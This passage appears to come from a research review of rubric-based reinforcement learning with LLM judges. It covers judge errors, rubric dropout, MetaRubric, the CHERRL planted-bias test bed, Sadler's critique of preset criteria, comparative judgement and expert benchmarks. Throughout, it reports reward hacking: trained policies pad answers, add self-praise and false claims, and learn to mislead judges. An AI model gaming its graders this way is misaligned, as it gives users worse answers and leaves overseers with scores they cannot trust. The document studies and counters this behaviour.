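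The same pattern appears on HealthBench, which uses different rubrics and another grader, GPT-4.1. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.6. Larger policies had the same problem. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate on the medical prompts also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

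The panel isn't always right. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro F1, where 100 is a perfect match. The strong training judge did as well as the panel, at about 80, and the weak one was only about five points lower. The exact exploitation rates depend on the panel's own errors, so the contrast between the two judges is more reliable evidence than any single percentage.

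The researchers used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 wrongly awarded credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The examples here use the blue-sky task.

- *Accepting part of a compound criterion* (36.0 percent). The criterion requires the answer to say that air scatters blue light more and that this light reaches our eyes from all over the sky. The judge accepts the first half alone.
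- *Treating implied content as stated* (34.6 percent). The answer says that air affects some colours more than others, and the judge infers that it means blue.
- *Matching too loosely* (29.4 percent). The judge accepts a statement that air bends blue light, or a general paragraph about sunlight, as a statement about scattering.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training or between domains, and it was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The judges accepted partly met criteria even though the grading instructions told them to reject a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting compound criteria could prevent some of these errors, but not those where a judge infers content that isn't there.

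### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues next had the same panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The table shows the average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

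| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The training rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria against errors and other unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, for the second.

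A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubric rewards. The policy's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more of the presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, though not a higher proportion of them. The extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims, and a rubric could discourage this by penalising each false claim. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining the policy with a different balance of criteria.

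HealthBench's rubrics are less one-sided, with 22.5 percent of the weight on unwanted content. On HealthBench, judges with and without the rubric chose the same answer in 58.5 percent of pairs, compared with 27.8 percent for the training rubrics. Both figures use majority votes and exclude ties. The prompts also differed, so the balance of criteria may not be the only reason for the difference.

The judges without the rubrics still had written criteria, which described levels for the five qualities. They were also instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a detailed rubric for each question with a general standard that favors accuracy and brevity, and no physician decided which standard suited patients better. Still, a loss of almost three points in conciseness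 is hard to dismiss, and training on the weighted sum in the ProRubric experiment produced a similar loss of appropriateness.

### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubric. Training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. In science, the trained policy still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the original model. A better judge avoids giving credit wrongly, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Policies trained on judges that reason before grading can also learn to mislead other judges.

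If the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, a developer needs some other sign of when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubric. The policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. A program then measures how likely the policy would be to write the same words without it:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

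A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it would with one.

Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to tell when the panel's score had peaked. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the highest training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

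The method works because the policy already writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. The original medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the rubric, about twice its highest score without the rubric during training with the weak judge. But the gap can't reveal a faulty rubric. If the criteria encourage long answers, the answers written with the rubric in view will be long too, and moving closer to them will look like progress.

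### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a fixed criterion at every step of training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this harder by randomly leaving some criteria out of the reward at each step. Within a step, all answers to a prompt share the same criteria so that their rewards are comparable.

Dropout makes the reward for a trick less steady, but doesn't lower its average over many steps relative to the other criteria. If half the criteria drop out, an answer that leads its group only because it includes "just like at sunset" loses its lead about half the time, but an answer that is better on ten criteria usually stays ahead whichever five remain. The researchers offer this as an intuition about why the method works, not as a proof.

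Qwen3 models were trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, checked their answers every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Best" is the highest score during 600 steps, and "late" is the average over the last 200.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
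|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the policy trained with half the criteria lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 for the policy trained on full rubrics. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than the dropout policy averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is, or needs to keep training for other reasons.

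Late in training, answers from the ordinary science run were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. Dropping some of the criteria preserved more of the content that is harder to produce, such as comparisons and discussions of limitations. Dropping 60 percent of them was too much, and the late medical score fell half a point below the ordinary run's.

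Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three drop out together only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which improved scores late in training at every model size. They also tested an existing method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which a set of answers differs most. Its medical score late in training was 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training.

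Every condition had only one training run, so the medical differences of one or two points could be partly chance. Claude graded against the benchmarks' rubrics, so it couldn't penalise faults that those rubrics omit. *RubricArmor* repairs rubrics before training and presents this as a complement to dropout, because dropout acts at a different stage.

### Requiring evidence and revising criteria

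In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) focus on credit given for content that is completely absent, which they call vacuous credit. In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

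To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied one criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit for 93.1 and 95.0 percent. Both judges gave less credit when required content was missing, but still far too much. If GPT-5.5 failed to delete some of the required content, these results would overstate the judges' errors.

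In the MetaRubric method, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the answer or another permitted source supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so an answer that scores 0.9 for satisfaction but 0.1 for the presence of the content earns at most 0.1. Another part of the reward comes from a small model that must answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, so it can't find facts that the response leaves out.

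Each training prompt also has a second version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and has its own version of the rubric. A policy that gives the same safe advice in both cases will miss the criteria that depend on that fact.

Training proceeds in stages, and the rubric can change between them. The method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, with limits that prevent an optional requirement from outweighing an essential one. A model also rewrites loose wording, changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", for example. The method accepts a rewrite only if it agrees better with reference verdicts on cases set aside for testing, and if a review confirms that the original requirement hasn't changed. These checks guard against the risk that a rubric revised from a policy's answers will drift towards whatever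 the policy already does.

Compared with training under a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench Hard. These gains come from the new scores, paired prompts, questions and revised criteria together, so they don't measure what the revisions alone contributed. They suggest that shifting weight during training isn't always harmful, although it was in the dropout experiment. But MetaRubric uses a different rule from that experiment and limits how far each weight can move.

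### Adjusting for length

A developer can also correct a score for length, so that a model gains less by writing longer responses. HealthBench's usual score is a weighted sum with no such correction, so length affects it only by changing which criteria a response meets.

Adjusting for length could greatly change the results from Mahmoud and colleagues. On HealthBench prompts, training raised the policy's score from 21.2 to 30.8 percent while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Deducting 7 points for every 1,000 extra characters would cancel the whole gain, and deducting 3.5 would leave half of it. Neither rate is obviously right, and both would penalize a useful extra sentence, such as one that tells a parent when to go to hospital, as much as a repeated disclaimer of the same length.

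AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in the checklist study, has a version that controls for answer length. Checklist training raised the policy's ordinary score by 2.7 points but its length-controlled score by 0.9. Training with Skywork as the grader raised the ordinary score by 11.3 points and the length-controlled score by 5.3. Much of the apparent improvement under both graders was therefore associated with longer answers.

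Correcting the final test doesn't change what the policy learned. To change that, the developer has to put the correction into the training reward. Even then, shorter answers may keep the same faults, as they largely did in the ProRubric experiment.

### A test bed with a planted bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's habits a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL that makes both visible. It adds a known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

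training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four possible features are particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The program records the bonus and the ordinary score separately, so researchers can see when the bonus rises but the ordinary score doesn't.

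The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for medicine. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. It didn't appear with blessings in instruction following or with the special format in medicine, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance and so rarely received the bonus.

The policy began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature was already more common in good answers. In instruction following, the particular words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and hacking began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and hacking began at step 478. This pattern comes from six runs, but it suggests that a superficial feature that often accompanies good work, such as a tidy summary, may be among the first things a policy exploits.

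After the policy discovered a bias, it seemed to exploit it faster when the feature was easier to produce. When asked directly, the model could write the special format only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three features. The format was also the only bias that didn't spread quickly once hacking began.

Hacking also damaged performance on the task. The medical policy scored 47.4 on HealthBench after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise, which was below the untrained model's 42.8. Some hacked policies still scored as well as before on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark could have missed the damage.

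Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking, and they can check its findings against the known starting points. Detecting hacking in real training is likely to be harder, because a real judge has many overlapping biases and none is added as a separate half-point bonus. The ordinary judge in CHERRL is also a language model, so a policy could exploit its hidden biases while the score used to measure quality kept rising.

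## When does open-ended judgement do better?

In the medical experiments, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to one that had learned to satisfy the rubric. Sadler (2009), an education researcher, warned of this kind of mismatch in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He argues that any list of criteria fixed in advance will misjudge some work, however carefully people write and apply it.

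### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler's argument concerns tasks with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Sadler excludes technical work whose quality depends entirely on measurable properties, such as whether a solution works, how efficient it is and how well it handles hard cases.

The evidence comes from conversations with academics about how they mark. Experienced markers often find that the total from a rubric doesn't match their view of the whole work. An essay may seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, while another does well on every criterion but still seems mediocre. Many markers then adjust the criterion scores until the total gives the grade they think is right. Sadler doesn't count how often the mismatch occurs, so the conversations show that it exists but not that it is common.

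Open-ended judgement can do better partly because a rubric lists only some of the criteria that could matter. Rubrics for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists, and that collection was incomplete. Some works will therefore have an important feature that the rubric omits, and the marker may recognise its importance only on seeing the work. Markers can't use such an "emergent" criterion openly, because the students were told that only the listed criteria would count.

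A developer training a policy is not bound by such a promise and can add the criterion before the next training run, so the argument is weaker against a rubric that somebody keeps revising. But every version still has gaps, and training can lead a policy to exploit them before anyone notices.

Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. A set passes if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that is less than excellent on some criterion, or a poor work that does well on all of them. The original blue-sky rubric fails the second part, because disconnected fragments could meet all five criteria. RubricArmor's attacking model automates that part of the test, but it doesn't search for brilliant answers that lose marks under the rubric.

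Sadler also argues that experts recognise some qualities they can't put into words and can teach only through shared experience. The chatbot study supports this, since people agreed with each other about flattery more often than judges with the same written instructions agreed with them. Readers of the Korean essays, however, hardly agreed about natural phrasing. A quality that nobody can define may still be worth grading if experts recognise it in the same answers, which a developer can measure.

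The remaining arguments concern how markers use criteria. Adding up points lets good presentation compensate for failing to address the task. It also ignores interactions between criteria. In the blue-sky case, for example, leaving "wavelength" unexplained does less harm if the everyday example makes its meaning obvious. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, any of which might matter. Grouping criteria handles some of these cases. In the ProRubric experiment, a single overall score from a judge that could see the criteria worked about as well as grouping. This supports Sadler's view on combining criteria, but not on abandoning them.

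Human markers also tend to form an overall view first and then distribute points to match it. Scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces this problem in an LLM judge, but the judge then can't account for interactions between the criteria.

Sadler acknowledges that the weaknesses of rubrics don't by themselves justify traditional holistic grading, which has serious faults too, including marker fatigue, bias and standards that drift over a long session. The argument for holistic grading is that it lets markers take more into account, but it also lets them consider things that shouldn't count.

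### Comparative judgement

Comparative judgement keeps the expert's overall view but asks for less precision. Assessors decide only which of two works is better. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* traces the method to a law Thurstone published in 1927, under which a series of such choices can place things on a single scale. A program fits the scale, often with the Bradley–Terry model also used for reward models, and gives each work a score that reflects the assessors' shared view. Pollitt pointed out in 2012 that differences in severity disappear, because a severe assessor can't lower both scores in a pair.

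The reported reliability can be very high. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and report a reliability of 0.97. Studies of the method usually calculate the scale separation reliability:

reliability = (variance of estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of estimated scores

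If the scores have a variance of 2 and the average squared error is 0.2, the coefficient is 0.90. But if something stretches the scale until the variance is 4 while the estimated error stays the same, the coefficient rises to 0.95, even though the ranking is no more accurate.

Adaptive pairing may inflate the reliability coefficient. An adaptive program uses earlier results to choose the next pairs, typically works that seem close in quality. A work that loses its first few comparisons by bad luck will then mostly meet other low-scoring works and have little chance to move up. The formula treats the resulting gap as a real difference in quality. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) reviews research showing that the coefficient can be too high with certain adaptive methods and when assessors apply different standards. It adds that Pollitt's claim that comparative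 judgement is more reliable than rubrics came from a study with adaptive pairing and this coefficient, and is probably too optimistic. Whitehouse and Pollitt also used adaptive pairing, so their 0.97 may be inflated.

Researchers disagree about how many comparisons are enough. Verhavert and colleagues, in a meta-analysis cited by the 2022 paper, recommend between 12 and 37 for each work, depending on the reliability required. The 2022 paper's simulations suggest 41, but they had a harder target, which was to estimate accurately how far apart the works are. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and conclude that ten are generally sufficient. They consider the coefficient a usable stand-in for agreement between assessors, but advise requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Because each comparison involves two answers,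 100 answers need 500 comparisons at ten each and 2,050 at 41 each.

The number of judgements also makes it harder to compare comparative judgement fairly with rubrics. An essay that appears in ten comparisons is judged ten times, while an ordinary exam essay may have only one marker. If one marker's scores had a reliability of 0.65, averaging the scores of five independent markers would raise it to about 0.90. Some of the advantage of comparative judgement may therefore come from having more judgements, which would help rubric marking too.

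The preference rankings used to train early chatbots are a form of comparative judgement and share its main limitation: even a highly reliable scale does not show why one piece of work ranks above another. The choice of judges also matters, and Whitehouse and Pollitt report evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging.

### When facts add up to a judgement

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people reach the same judgement when they assess the facts separately. They wrote rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

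One group of online workers reported whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. A program recorded a violation if a worker reported any of them. Another group read the rule, decided whether the image or comment broke it, and then selected the features that justified the decision. Each group provided 20 labels for each of 2,000 items in every setting.

The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the factual labels produced more violations. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For meals, 37.8 percent of all images received significantly different labels, as did 63.3 percent of the images workers disagreed on. Telling the factual group about the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference.

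The program's rule can't fully explain this, because the people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Image and text models trained on the factual labels were harsher too, wrongly reporting violations more often in all four settings. Their loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from discarding at least half the training data.

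Suppose 12 of 20 people call a comment obscene, but only 8 of 20 think it breaks a rule against obscenity. A program that removes whatever the majority calls obscene will remove a comment that most people would leave up. A rubric works in much the same way, because it uses a formula to turn verdicts about what an answer contains into a conclusion about whether it is good. Even if the verdict on each criterion is accurate, the total may not match a direct judgement.

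The harshness probably depended on the features being faults. If people more readily report a borderline feature when nothing depends on it, a rubric that rewards features could produce scores that are too generous instead. The experiment didn't test this, and its graders were people, not LLM judges. Its features were also vaguer than good descriptive criteria, since "large" can describe many dogs. A list of the technical terms an answer must explain would leave less room for a difference.

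A developer can check for the problem by having people judge a sample of answers directly, then choosing the pass mark that best reproduces their decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues also recommend testing models on direct judgements, which they treat as the target because the system is meant to reproduce them. Someone who wants a rule applied to the letter could reasonably prefer the factual labels.

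### Expert comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI relied on direct judgement for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The outputs can be complex. For example, one engineering task calls for a 3D model and a presentation (The Decoder, *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*).

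In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with that of a professional in the same occupation, without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, as good or worse. According to Snorkel AI's *GDPval*, the task writers also wrote detailed rubrics to make the grading consistent, so the experts may have used written criteria even though their judgement was open-ended.

OpenAI also trained an experimental grader to predict the experts' ratings. It agreed with them 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, according to the research catalogue Empirical Economics of AI. The grader had more room to improve than this five-point gap suggests, because even when experts disagree with each other 29 percent of the time, a grader could in principle match them about 85 percent of the time on average. Snorkel AI says the grader is not yet reliable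 enough to replace experts. These are 2025 figures, and newer graders may do better.

A single comparison by a professional seems about as noisy as one by the contractors who ranked early chatbot answers, though the tasks and rating options differed. GDPval reduces the noise by averaging comparisons over many tasks.

### When a program can check the outcome

Some open-ended tasks can be done in many ways but lead to a conclusion that a program can check. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 such tasks. An AI agent receives raw data, including measurements of gene activity across a tissue, and must recover a scientific conclusion. One task asks which patterns of gene activity characterise the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. The agent chooses its own method but answers in a fixed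 vocabulary, so a program can grade the answer as right or wrong.

The three best systems each passed only 8 of 72 attempts. To measure partial progress, the researchers wrote a rubric for each task covering the decisions any sound analysis should get right, such as making the correct biological comparison. Four LLM judges scored 792 attempts. Only 5.9 percent of the 792 had passed, but 94.2 percent of the attempts with scores from all four judges earned some credit.

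This denser signal could help in training. If every attempt had a 5.9 percent chance of passing, about 61 percent of groups of eight attempts would tie at zero under a pass-or-fail reward. But the researchers didn't train a model on the rubric scores, so the benefit is untested.

The judges agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.93, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with passing. Passes were so rare that even a fairly good predictor would have a low correlation. A more informative figure is how often a passing attempt outscored a failing one, which was about 79 percent of the time. Even so, only 34.2 percent of attempts in the top-scoring tenth reached the right conclusion. The table compares the two measures for six of the models, all running in the same software.

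| Model | Attempts passed, out of 72 | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | about 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | about 56% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash would rank below four models by rubric score, even though they passed at most half as often. All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and agents from those companies received the highest rubric scores. The judges may have favoured a familiar style, or the rubrics may have suited the way those agents work. Agreement among these four judges can't rule out either explanation.

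The pass-or-fail check can reject valid conclusions that nobody anticipated. Diks and colleagues also had to drop many candidate tasks because they couldn't reliably reproduce the expected conclusion from the data. They therefore keep the check as the official score and use the rubric to diagnose failures and find answers that may need correcting.

### Mixed arrangements

When no program can check the outcome, a developer can score answers with the rubric and use overall judgements to audit the scores. At intervals during training, experts would compare the policy's latest answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. If the rubric score rises while the policy wins fewer comparisons, the developer should pause training and ask the experts why they preferred the older answers. Their reasons may reveal what Sadler calls emergent criteria,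 which the developer can consider adding to the rubric. With 200 independent comparisons, the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 percentage points, which is too wide to detect small changes but narrow enough to detect a collapse like the one in the medical experiments.

An audit should also include cases chosen because the two kinds of judgement seem to conflict. Diks and colleagues read 75 attempts by hand, including failures with high rubric scores and passes with low ones. Sadler's test of whether criteria are sufficient uses the same two kinds of case. An LLM judge could do the audit more cheaply, but it might share the training judge's errors. Either way, the results should not be used in the reward, because the policy would then learn to satisfy the auditor too.

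A rubric can also include a criterion that leaves room for judgement but requires a reason. The blue-sky rubric could add: "A twelve-year-old would come away with a correct idea of why the sky is blue. If not, quote the sentence that would mislead or lose the child, or name the missing step." This would give the grader a reason to fail the disconnected fragments that passed the original five criteria.

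The people who judged violations for Balagopalan and colleagues also reached a verdict first, then chose their reasons from a list. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler describes holistic evaluation as making an overall judgement and then unpacking it. A reason given after a verdict may not be what produced it, but a reviewer can still dispute the reason, and one that recurs across many answers can become a descriptive criterion.

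This kind of criterion is risky in training, because a policy may learn to write answers that merely persuade the judge. A developer could give it a small weight, or leave it out of the reward and use it only in the audit. Graders could also note important features that the rubric omits, without changing the score, and the developer could then decide whether to add them to the next version of the rubric.
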